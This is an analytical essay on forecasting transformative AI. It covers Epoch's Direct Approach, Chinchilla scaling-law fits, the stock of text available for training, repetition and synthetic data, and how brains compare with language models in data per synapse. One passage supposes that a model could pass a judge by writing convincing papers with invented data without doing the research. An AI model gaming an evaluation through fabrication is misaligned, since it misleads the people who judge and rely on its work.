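In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere calls the Direct Approach elegant but finds the slowdown factor irritating, because a judge who knew that she updated 50 times too slowly could update 50 times faster. He suspects that people also make errors, sometimes taking evidence for a human author as evidence for a machine.

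The paper answers the first complaint, which applies to a judge who sees all the evidence and underreacts to it, but not to one who notices only one token in 50, because she can't correct for what she missed. Errors are harder to account for, because if they were frequent enough, the judge's total would barely move in the right direction, and she might never become both confident and right.

Sempere also worries about a model that is nearly perfect except for an occasional giveaway, like the badly drawn hands in machine-made pictures. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly except that, about once every 220 tokens, it writes something no person would. Its reducible loss is then about 0.0045, which is the target. The formula gives it a k of 21,000, but an attentive reader would catch it at the first slip, after about 220 tokens. If all of a model's remaining loss came from slips like this,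 a k of 21,000 would require a loss nearly 100 times lower, and N would have to be around 10^21.

Real models' loss doesn't all come from obvious blunders, so 10^21 isn't a serious estimate. The example shows that the same loss can be easy or hard to detect, depending on which mistakes produce it. Training loss measures how well the model predicts human text, while the judge reads text the model wrote. Training loss is therefore a good guide to what the judge can detect only if the model rarely writes things that people wouldn't.

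To test this, Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Volunteers would earn rewards for being quick and for being right about as often as they claimed. Comparing the volunteers' performance with the ideal judge's would give a value for s. Repeating the test with different models and kinds of text would show whether s stays constant, as Barnett and Besiroglu predict. They think experiments could reduce the uncertainty in the compute estimate by several orders of magnitude. For k, they suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing its predictions with the compute it took to master each game.

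### Does the scaling law hold that far?

A model with 2 to 4 × 10^15 parameters is 120,000 to 260,000 times larger than the largest model in the Chinchilla experiments. Under the refit, it also needs 44,000 times as many tokens as the longest of those training runs, and under the original fit, more than 4 million times as many.

Barnett lists this among the known problems with his method. He says he wouldn't put too much trust in the Chinchilla law, but that Cotra also has to extrapolate over many orders of magnitude. This reply is fair for her data rule but less convincing for her model size, which doesn't depend on a scaling law.

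If the law has the right form, errors in its exponents have a limited effect on N. Besiroglu and colleagues give α a standard error of 0.02. Moving α by that much changes N by a little more than a factor of two, if the parameter term is held fixed at its value for a billion parameters, where data are plentiful. Epoch AI's interactive model assumes more uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on both exponents. If it draws α and A independently, it also exaggerates the effect on N, because a fit with a lower α would also have a lower A.

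There is some evidence that the law's form itself is inaccurate for long training runs. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) points out that Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost entirely at ratios below about 100 tokens per parameter. It fits the law repeatedly, adding longer runs each time, and concludes that the original law overestimates how much a model gains from extra training data. This is a problem for the original constants, which imply that reaching the target with the least compute takes 530 tokens per parameter. The refit implies only 11, which is within the range the experiments covered, although the model would still be far larger than any in the experiments.

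The law also describes web text, but the target concerns scientific papers. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) illustrates how much the constants can vary. One of its fits puts the irreducible loss at 1.857 for Wikipedia, and another puts it at 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational text. The constants also depend on the choice of training runs, and two choices on Wikipedia gave values for A of 4.26 million and 239. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the law applies only to the models and data behind it. Measurements on scientific text might raise or lower N, and neither is obviously more likely.

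### What lies beneath the reducible loss

The uncertainty about E, the irreducible loss, is much larger than the target of 0.0045. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, nearly seven times the target. Under the original fit, the target model would have a total loss of 1.698, but under the refit no model can have a loss below 1.817. When Schaeffer and colleagues added a constant to every model's parameter count, the fitted E ranged from 1.565 to 1.897, depending on the constant.

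An error in E affects N and D only indirectly, by changing the other four constants in the fit. E doesn't appear in the formulas for N and D, which use only the loss above E. Sempere calls E a dangling parameter because researchers can estimate it only together with the other constants.

More seriously, E may not be the entropy of human text. A commenter on Barnett's post argues that E is only the lowest loss one architecture can reach with one training method on one dataset. Barnett replies that a sufficiently flexible model should approach the true entropy, but concedes that the models used to fit the Chinchilla law probably wouldn't, partly because they predict from only a limited amount of preceding text.

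Any gap between E and the true entropy puts a ceiling on k. Suppose the divergence from human text could never fall below 0.01 nats per token, however large the model. With s at 53, k could then never exceed 1.76 × 53/0.01 ≈ 9,300 tokens. The model could pass for a person over the length of one paper but not two, and the median target of 21,000 tokens would be out of reach at any N. The existing fits are far too imprecise to detect a gap of 0.01. Developers could close it by changing the architecture, for example with a longer context, but the new models would follow a scaling law with different constants.

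The paper also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, meaning roughly that its statistics don't change over time and that a long enough sample is representative of the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu say this isn't strictly true of natural language but may be a useful approximation. Sempere thinks the assumption is mostly reasonable, though he wonders whether it could fail for texts that contain new discoveries. That would matter because new discoveries are the reason to expect a model that writes scientific papers to be transformative.

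### Why the result is only a soft upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu present their compute estimate as an upper bound, so the N it implies is also best read as an upper bound. Imitating a scientist perfectly should be harder than doing useful science, because it includes reproducing habits of style that have nothing to do with the results. Developers may also find a more efficient route than imitation. Barnett admits that the bound could be too far above the real requirement to be of much use, and he thinks the most likely outcome is that the method proves useless for forecasting. He proposes it anyway because he expects the existing alternatives to be even worse.

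The bound is soft because the real requirement could also be higher. Barnett simplifies research to writing good papers, reasoning that a good paper that isn't fraudulent must come from research done properly. But a judge who sees only the text can't always tell whether the experiments took place, so a model could learn to pass the test by writing convincing papers with invented data, without being able to do the research. Giving the judge tools and unlimited time, as the definition of k allows, would make the fraud easier to detect, but would also lower s and so raise N.

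Epoch AI tries to turn the bound into a central estimate. Its interactive model moves every compute requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP by multiplying the distance in powers of ten by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. On the original constants, the best model size for that budget is about 20 times smaller than for 10^35 FLOP, or roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, the same as Cotra's central figure. The agreement is weak evidence, because the factor of 5/7 is a judgement and a slightly different factor would give a different size.

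### What happened to the forecast after the refit

Besiroglu and colleagues say their correction may require changes to many earlier results, including Epoch's own upper bound on the compute needed to replace human researchers. Convergence Analysis estimated the effect by putting the new constants into a copy of Epoch's Python notebook.

| Constants in the notebook | Median compute (FLOP) | Median year |
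|---|---|---|
| Original | 10^36 | 2054 |
| Refit | 10^34 | 2044 |
| Refit with the five excluded runs | 10^33 | 2040 |

The drop from the first row to the second is about the same size as the drop at the median guesses. The notebook's medians are higher, and Convergence Analysis warns that the notebook doesn't match the interactive model, probably because it uses different values for s and k. The last row suggests that the data term is fragile. Adding five training runs to the other 240 raises B from about 2,100 to 12,500, with a standard error of about 61,600. The parameter constants barely change, and N at the median guesses stays around 10^15.

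The interactive model's forecast has changed several times. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the version released in May 2023 gave, by default, a median of 2036 and a 70 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2050. Epoch AI's page now gives a median of 2029 and an 85 per cent chance by 2050. The page's revision log lists new estimates for algorithmic progress and investment, the adjustment for the upper bound and several bug fixes. The log ends in March 2024, a month before the refit came out, and the page still gives the original exponents.

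The page also gives A as 306, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 406.4. If this is more than a misprint and the simulation also uses 306, the model's N is less than half what the original law would give.

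## How many training tokens would a brain-scale model need, and do that many exist?

Both methods assume that a developer can get as much data as the formula requires. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need quadrillions of training tokens, but the public web probably has a few hundred trillion tokens of usable text.

### What the scaling laws require

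To find the compute-optimal number of tokens for a given model size, rearrange the balance condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β:

D = (βB × N^α/(αA))^(1/β)

With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and N = 3 × 10^14, N^α is about 108,000 and βB/(αA) is 4.55, so

D ≈ 493,000^(1/0.3658) ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 tokens

| Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Training FLOP at 20 per parameter | Tokens, refit | Tokens, original fit |
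|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^16 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^31 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 9.7 × 10^16 |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 4.1 × 10^17 |

For the middle size, the original fit requires 26 times as many tokens as the refit. With the rounded exponents in the published paper, it would require more than 50 times as many. The refit agrees better with the other ways of measuring the ratio, so 4 to 6 × 10^15 tokens is the more plausible requirement. Training would take 6.6 × 10^30 FLOP under the refit and 1.7 × 10^32 FLOP under the original fit.

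Cotra measures training data in horizons of experience rather than tokens. At a reading speed of about five tokens a second, her 6.5 × 10^14 data points equal 10^17 tokens if the horizon length is in the middle of the short-horizon band. The medium-horizon version needs about a thousand times as many, which could only come from something like the simulated worlds she describes.

### How much text there is

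The most widely used estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They took 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they knew, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and calculated the index size that those counts implied. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

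An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000/4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^14 tokens

Running the calculation with the full uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

As a check, they estimated how much text people have ever put online. They estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling this by the number of users in each earlier year and adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes pages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web. It is still about half of what the middle model needs at 20 tokens per parameter.

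Two adjustments turn the 510 trillion into a stock that developers could use:

- **Quality.** Much web text is spam, duplication or noise. Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much text researchers had discarded to get the best models, and concluded that 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough.
- **Repetition.** A model can learn more from a text by reading it several times. They multiply the stock by three to five to allow for this.

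The adjustments nearly cancel out. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the repetition factor is about four, that is about 75 trillion distinct tokens.

The 2022 version of the paper estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and projected that developers would use them up by 2024. The web hardly grew over the next two years, but the estimate rose thirtyfold because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeated text was more useful than they had thought. Another such discovery could change the estimate again.

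Villalobos and colleagues projected when developers will run out of text by combining two forecasts of dataset size. One extends the historical growth of about 2.4 times a year, and the other follows the expected growth of training compute at 20 tokens per parameter. In the median projection, a single training run uses the whole stock in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. The date is a year or more earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal. A compute-optimal run at the median date would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP and train a model of 2 × 10^13 parameters, one-fifteenth of Cotra's central size.

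*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 paper for the claim that training sets would match the stock of public text in 2026, the early end of the 2024 paper's range. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 per cent a year, compared with a fourfold annual increase in the compute developers use for training. At 3 per cent, the stock would take about a century to grow twentyfold.

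The next table divides each model's requirement by 300 trillion.

| Parameters | 20 per parameter | Refit | Original fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 7 times the stock | 4 times | 90 times |
| 3 × 10^14 | 20 times | 12 times | 320 times |
| 10^15 | 67 times | 38 times | 1,400 times |

Even a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would not be enough for any of these models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the middle-sized model would need six times that many.

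Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Those writers would need nearly 70 years to produce 6 × 10^15 tokens.

### Repeating the text

The allowance for repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, or passes through the data. Training for four epochs was almost as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for one epoch.

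They describe the value of repetition with the formula

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* controls how quickly repeats lose their value, and its fitted value is about 15. Four epochs are then worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as many distinct tokens. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.5 times as many, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times as many.

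The stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes about four epochs, so multiplying it by 16 would count those epochs twice. Training on 75 trillion distinct tokens for 16 epochs would give about 790 trillion effective tokens, and repeating them endlessly would give 1,200 trillion. Further repetition can therefore add about 0.4 orders of magnitude to the 300 trillion in practice and 0.6 at the limit. Repetition alone wouldn't provide enough tokens for even the smallest model in the table.

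Later work suggests that this is too optimistic for large models. The formula assumes that an extra epoch can never do harm, but in practice a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and left most of those runs out of their fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead add a penalty for it to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty is

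P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The harm from repetition grows with the number of parameters per distinct token. Their more detailed versions fit better, and in these the harm grows faster than in proportion to both R and N/U.

A brain-scale model with 3 × 10^14 parameters and 75 trillion distinct tokens would have four parameters per token. Lovelace and colleagues tested a similar ratio at a much smaller scale. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, their scaling law predicted that 2.2 billion parameters and only three epochs would be best, while the older law predicted 950 million parameters and seven epochs. When they trained both models, the larger one's loss was about 0.09 nats lower. The best number of epochs also depends on the compute budget, so three isn't a general limit. But if repetition hurts large models this much, the four epochs in Epoch AI's estimate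 may already be about as many as a brain-scale model can use.

Better training methods seem to reduce the problem. Kim and colleagues restricted themselves to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. With the usual settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual strength. After that, the loss kept falling as they made the model larger, up to 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text. (A brain-scale model trained on 75 trillion distinct tokens would be about 80 times the compute-optimal size, so it would be within the range of ratios they tested.)

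They reduced the loss further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. The best single model did as well as the baseline would with 2.1 times as much text, and an ensemble of five did as well as the baseline would with 3.75 times as much. They extrapolated that this factor would reach 5.17 with infinitely many infinitely large models. The baseline already used the best number of epochs, so these gains of 0.3 to 0.7 orders of magnitude are in addition to those from repeating the text.

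If 16 epochs worked as well as Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts, and the gains from the single model and the ensemble of five carried over, 75 trillion distinct tokens would be worth about 1.6 to 3 × 10^15. That might be enough for 10^14 parameters but would fall short for 3 × 10^14. The main reason for doubt is that Kim and colleagues tested at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens. Their fitted curves predict about the same advantage at larger scales, but the web has nearly 50,000 times as much distinct text as they tested.

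Baron and colleagues confirm that the details of training matter. With 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. When they adjusted the training settings to the size of the run and added ensembles, the loss fell below 3.20 nats at 10^20 FLOP and was still falling. Gains from other methods may be smaller. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that randomly hiding parts of the input during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

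Code can also replace some of the missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues filled up to half of a training set with Python and saw no deterioration on language tasks, so they count code as doubling the data. But their training set had only 84 billion tokens. Doubling 75 trillion tokens of text would require another 75 trillion tokens of code, and The Stack, the collection they used, has about 3 terabytes, or roughly a trillion tokens.

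### Private text

Most text that people write never appears in a search engine. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount on closed platforms by dividing the text on each of a few large sites by that site's share of web traffic. Facebook has about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments and 3.6 per cent of traffic, which implies about 3,000 trillion tokens in total. The same calculation with Reddit gives only 140 trillion. The average across four sites is 760 trillion, which the researchers expect to be right only to within a factor of ten.

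They estimate that messaging apps hold more than 1,000 trillion tokens, and that email would provide about 625 trillion if one message in ten is original. The email figure covers a single year, but they compare it with stocks built up over a decade. If old email survives, the email total could be several times larger.

By one estimate, counting closed platforms and messages but not email could bring the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, about six times the median estimate for the indexed web (0.8 orders of magnitude more). The extra text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Adding ten years of email at the present rate could raise the total to about 9,000 trillion tokens, 1.2 orders of magnitude more than the indexed web.

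These figures are useful only if the text is as good as web pages, which seems unlikely. The average WhatsApp message in the sample has fewer than six words. Training on private messages would also violate their writers' privacy, and competing companies own different parts of the stock of private text. A single company using its own platform might add a few tenths of an order of magnitude, but using all the private text in the world would require a major change in law or public attitudes.

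### Images and video

To compare pictures with text, Villalobos and colleagues count each image as 30 tokens and each second of video as one image. They chose 30 as an intermediate value. One earlier study suggests that an image has at least as much information as three tokens of text, while image models often divide a picture into hundreds of tokens, many of them redundant.

People take perhaps a couple of trillion photographs a year, which the paper converts to 300 trillion tokens over ten years. For video, it starts from the 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute, divides by YouTube's 7 per cent share of traffic, and reports 1,350 trillion tokens. This seems too low by a factor of three on the paper's own assumptions. Uploads of 500 hours a minute come to about a trillion seconds a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads would be 300 trillion tokens, and dividing by 7 per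 cent gives about 4,300 trillion.

With the published figures, images and video would increase the raw stock from 510 trillion to about 2,200 trillion tokens, or by 0.6 orders of magnitude. With the corrected video figure, the increase would be a full order of magnitude. But if most of what a language model can learn from video is in the speech, 30 tokens a second is too high. People speak at most four or five tokens a second, and at that rate the video total would fall to about 600 trillion.

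The exchange rate measures how much information a video contains, but a forecaster needs to know how much the video improves a model's reasoning or writing. A million videos of traffic contain a lot of information but probably teach a model little about chemistry. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that text and other kinds of data make each other more useful when a model trains on an even mix. An even mix would at best double the data, so this evidence supports an increase of about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

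Unlike text, video is easy to produce in bulk. If the 7 billion image sensors made in 2020 recorded for a year, they would capture 2 × 10^17 seconds of video. At the same conversion rate, this is 6 × 10^18 tokens, a thousand times what the middle model needs. Astronomy and genomics could provide around 10^18 tokens. The physical supply of data is enormous, but nobody has shown that a language model could benefit from most of it.

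### Text written by models

Models can produce almost any quantity of text. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. A developer who needed more could generate text specifically for training. Using a model to write the entire training set for a successor of the same size would add only a third to the training compute, because producing a token takes a forward pass but no backward pass.

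Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from model-generated text. A model trained only on human writing can't add facts missing from that writing, and it reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output became increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that a program can check generated mathematics, but ordinary prose has no comparable objective test.

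Generated text can still help a model learn more from existing human text. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, then trained a new model of the same size on those tokens mixed with text the first model had generated. The new model performed much better than the first. Its loss matched their estimate for an infinitely large single model trained without generated text, a loss the baseline would need about 2.3 times as much data to reach. They also trained a small model on the output of an eight-model ensemble, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

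A student model can outperform its only teacher. One explanation is that a model learns only some of the useful patterns in its data. A student that starts from different random values learns others, so training it on both the data and the teacher's output has an effect similar to averaging two models. If this is right, more generated text shouldn't help once the training method has found most of the patterns in the human text. An earlier study of reused data found that the benefit of paraphrased text levelled off in this way.

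For general prose, the evidence supports a gain of about 0.3 to 0.6 of an order of magnitude, much of which overlaps with the gains from ensembles and stronger weight decay. In mathematics, programming and games, a developer can generate many attempts and keep only those that pass a check, which adds information the model didn't have. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go entirely from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems from generated examples. The gain in these fields has no obvious ceiling, and one or two orders of magnitude is plausible. The main open question is whether skill at checkable problems carries over to work that is hard to check.

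### Experience from reinforcement learning

A model can also learn by acting and seeing what happens. Villalobos and colleagues mention learning from conversations with users, from sensors and from real experiments. They expect this to become necessary at some point if models are to know more about the world than people do.

Simulated experience is already plentiful. AlphaStar's 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft would be about 6 × 10^13 tokens if counted at the rate a person reads, or a fifth of the effective stock of text. At that rate, 6 × 10^15 tokens would be 38 million subjective years. If reinforcement learning takes about 10 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters on that much experience would take 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP, less than twice the compute needed to train it on the same amount of text.

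But a token of experience may teach a model much less than a token of text. When a model trains on text, it gets a correction after every token. If it writes a 10,000-token solution and learns only whether the answer was right, it gets at most one bit of information from the result. Developers can give more feedback by scoring each step, but someone then has to decide what counts as a good step. The Chinchilla law doesn't describe how loss falls with this kind of data, so a forecaster can't just add experience tokens to text tokens and put the total into the formula.

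The supply of tokens from experience also depends on how many useful environments exist. A simulator can run StarCraft millions of times, but learning drug discovery requires either a very good simulation of biology or real experiments, which take time. Experience could increase the token supply by one or two orders of magnitude for tasks that have an automatic check or a simulator that is inexpensive to run. For tasks that depend on slow feedback from the real world, it might add very little in the next few years.

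### A smaller model or an undertrained one

If these sources don't close the gap, a developer has to choose between training a model small enough for the available text and undertraining a brain-scale model, meaning training it on too few tokens. The Chinchilla law estimates how much undertraining raises the model's loss.

Suppose the supply is 3 × 10^14 effective tokens. Under the refit, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would have a parameter term of

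482.01/(3 × 10^14)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0044

and a data term of

2,085.43/(3 × 10^14)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0106

The reducible loss is the sum, 0.0150 nats per token. The table compares this with the alternatives, and its last column gives the k-performance each loss implies at Barnett and Besiroglu's median slowdown factor.

| Option | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Reducible loss | Tokens before recognition |
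|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, suited to the text | 2.2 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 | 3.9 × 10^28 | 0.0217 | 4,300 |
| Brain-scale, undertrained | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 5.4 × 10^29 | 0.0150 | 6,300 |
| Unlimited parameters | no limit | 3 × 10^14 | no limit | 0.0106 | 8,900 |
| Brain-scale, enough text | 3 × 10^14 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 6.6 × 10^30 | 0.0087 | 10,800 |

The shortage of text raises the brain-scale model's reducible loss by more than 70 per cent, from 0.0087 to 0.0150. Its loss is still lower than the smaller model's, but it takes 14 times the compute to train. Increasing the size further helps less and less, and a model with 10^15 parameters would still have a loss of 0.0135. Even unlimited parameters couldn't bring the loss below 0.0106, so no model trained on this much text could reach the Direct Approach's median target of 0.0045. Reaching that target would take at least 3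 × 10^15 tokens, ten times the stock, however large the model.

Villalobos and colleagues get a similar result with the same constants and 300 trillion tokens. They find that undertraining can give the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, but requires two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They think this could keep progress going, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years before a plateau.

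Data scarcity matters much more with the original constants. The undertrained brain-scale model would have a reducible loss of 0.036, compared with 0.011 if it had enough text. The smaller model suited to the text would have only 2.3 × 10^12 parameters and a loss of 0.057. Training the undertrained model would take 5.4 × 10^29 FLOP. A developer with unlimited text could match its loss with about 15 per cent of that compute, or 56 per cent under the refit. How much compute undertraining wastes therefore depends largely on the data exponent.

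The refit may also overestimate how well large models perform. Like Videau and colleagues, Xu and colleagues object to the law's additive form, and find that a law in which model size and data interact fits much better when data are scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues' law limits useful parameters as well as useful repetition. Excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, so the limit on parameters is less than 16 times the compute-optimal size for the distinct text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 75 trillion distinct tokens suit about 4 × 10^12 parameters, so the brain-scale model would perform as if it had fewer than 6 × 10^13. Putting that number into the refit raises the brain-scale model's predicted loss from 0.0150 to at least 0.018, which removes about half of its advantage over the smaller model.

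Even so, small experiments suggest that a developer with little text but a lot of compute should build a very large model. With 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss from models with 20 to 60 times the compute-optimal number of parameters, trained for 20 to 60 epochs. If the same multiples held for 75 trillion distinct tokens, the best model would have roughly 1 to 3 × 10^14 parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses. Training it would take about 7,000 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass, or around 10^31 FLOP, as much as training a brain-scale model on 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

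A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters takes 14 times as much compute per token to run as one with 2.2 × 10^13, which is a reason to prefer the smaller model. A developer might still train the large model and use its output to teach a smaller one, as Kim and colleagues did with their ensemble. The largest model trained would then be much larger than the one customers use.

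## Why does the brain learn from so little data for its size?

A person has lived for 10^9 seconds by the age of about 32, so a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses has 100,000 to a million synapses for every second of experience. By contrast, the usual rule for language models is 20 tokens of text for every parameter. Someone who read five tokens a second without a break for all 32 years would read 5 × 10^9 tokens. If the brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses, the estimate from direct counts, this is one token for every 40,000 synapses, or 800,000 times less than the rule's ratio.

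This is a problem for the brain-based method, which takes its model size from the brain but its data rule from artificial networks.

### What counts as a data point?

In AIhub's 2022 interview *What is AI?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, treats each eye fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, as a training example. He estimates that people make 5 to 10 billion fixations in a lifetime and have 100 trillion synapses, or at least 10,000 synapses per fixation.

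The shortfall is larger if we count the words people hear. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) estimates that a child hears about 100 million words by age ten. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, 3,000 times as many. Cotra equates those tokens with only about 100 lifetimes of reading, because she assumes a person who reads all the time.

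The shortfall is much smaller if sensory input is counted. The 2020 paper cites estimates of 10^7 bits a second for the capacity of human vision and 10^5 for hearing. To compare bits with tokens, suppose that a token of web text holds 1.82 nats of information, the irreducible loss in Epoch's refit. That is 2.6 bits, so 20 tokens hold about 52 bits.

The table applies several definitions to 10^9 seconds of life and 2 × 10^14 synapses.

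| What counts as data | Total by age 32 | Per synapse | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard, 10 million a year | 4 × 10^8 tokens | 2 × 10^−6 tokens | 9 million times |
| Reading without a break | 5 × 10^9 tokens | 2.5 × 10^−5 tokens | 800,000 times |
| Spikes at a typical synapse, 0.1 to 2 a second | 10^8 to 2 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^−7 to 10^−5 | 2 to 40 million times |
| Moments of activity at a fast firing rate, 300 a second | 3 × 10^11 | 0.0015 | 13,000 times |
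| Information in behaviour, 10 bits a second | 10^10 bits | 5 × 10^−5 bits | 1 million times |
| Vision, if 99 per cent is redundant | 10^14 bits | 0.5 bits | 100 times |
| Vision, full capacity | 10^16 bits | 50 bits | none |

The behaviour row comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), which reviews nearly a century of measurements of how fast people make decisions, type, speak and play games. One of its examples is Twenty Questions. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have picked from about 2^20, or a million, possible things. That choice amounts to about 20 bits and takes a few seconds, so the rate is 10 bits a second or less.

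The ratio of data to parameters also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If Hoffmann and colleagues had counted 1,000 tokens as one data point, their law would predict the same losses, but the rule of 20 would become 0.02. The token is still a natural unit for a transformer, because each token uses every parameter once. The nearest equivalent in the brain is a spike at a typical synapse, and using that unit gives the largest shortfall in the table.

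### A long childhood is expensive

One explanation is that brains evolved under a different trade-off between size and data from the one AI developers face. In C = 6ND, one per cent more parameters increases training compute by as much as one per cent more tokens. For an animal, a larger brain mainly requires more food, while a longer childhood makes it more likely to die before it reproduces. If gaining more experience reduced reproductive success more than growing a larger brain did, natural selection would have favoured brains with many synapses for each second of experience.

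A rough calculation can test whether this is enough. Suppose brains follow a Chinchilla-type scaling law with both exponents equal to one third, and one per cent more experience takes x times as many resources as one per cent more synapses. At the best split, one per cent more experience also reduces the loss x times as much as one per cent more synapses. The best ratio of data to synapses is therefore lower by a factor of x³ than it would be if x were 1.

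To explain a shortfall of 800,000, x would have to be about 93, meaning that one per cent more childhood would have to do about 93 times as much harm as one per cent more brain. The brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, so a one per cent bigger brain needs about 0.2 per cent more food. Two more months of childhood, about one per cent, would therefore have to do as much harm as needing 19 per cent more food, which is hard to believe. For a shortfall of 100, x is only 4.6, and two more months would have to be as bad as needing about 1 per cent more food, which seems quite plausible. The explanation therefore works much better if people learn a lot from what they see.

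### Do people learn mainly from their senses?

*Towards Machine Intelligence* (2016) argues that the brain learns a large amount from perception. With 10^14 synapses and a life of 10^9 seconds, it has room to store about 10^5 bits per second, and only perception could supply that much. But having room for the information doesn't show that the brain stores it. Most of what people see leaves no detectable memory, and the spare capacity might have some other use.

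*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations* examines whether the senses could supply enough information to set every synapse. It assumes 9 × 10^13 synapses and about 4 × 10^14 bits to specify them. If 99 per cent of the visual signal is redundant, 10^5 useful bits arrive each second, and supplying all the bits would take 133 years. That is about four times as long as a 32-year-old has lived, a small discrepancy given how rough the estimates are.

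People who are blind from birth lack about 99 per cent of the combined capacity of vision and hearing, yet they still learn to speak and reason. So most visual data can't be necessary for the abilities that matter most to forecasters. Touch and hearing may give blind people much of the same knowledge about objects and space, but with far fewer bits. This suggests that raw sensory capacity greatly overstates the amount of useful data, and that the brain's true shortfall of data for its size is well above zero.

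### Does the brain have a better learning rule?

The brain might get more out of each example. Cotra points out that training a model to do something consistently takes many more examples than teaching a person a similar skill. The comparison is partly unfair because an adult learning a new card game can draw on decades of experience, and a trained language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples. Counting all the data in a person's lifetime avoids this problem, and by most counts people still learn from far less data than models do.

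Hinton's views on this have changed. In a 2020 interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI godfather Geoff Hinton*, he said that AI needed a massive increase in scale and that GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than the brain. In a later television interview with Scott Pelley, quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that chatbots with about a trillion connections know far more than a person with 100 trillion. He took this as a sign that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

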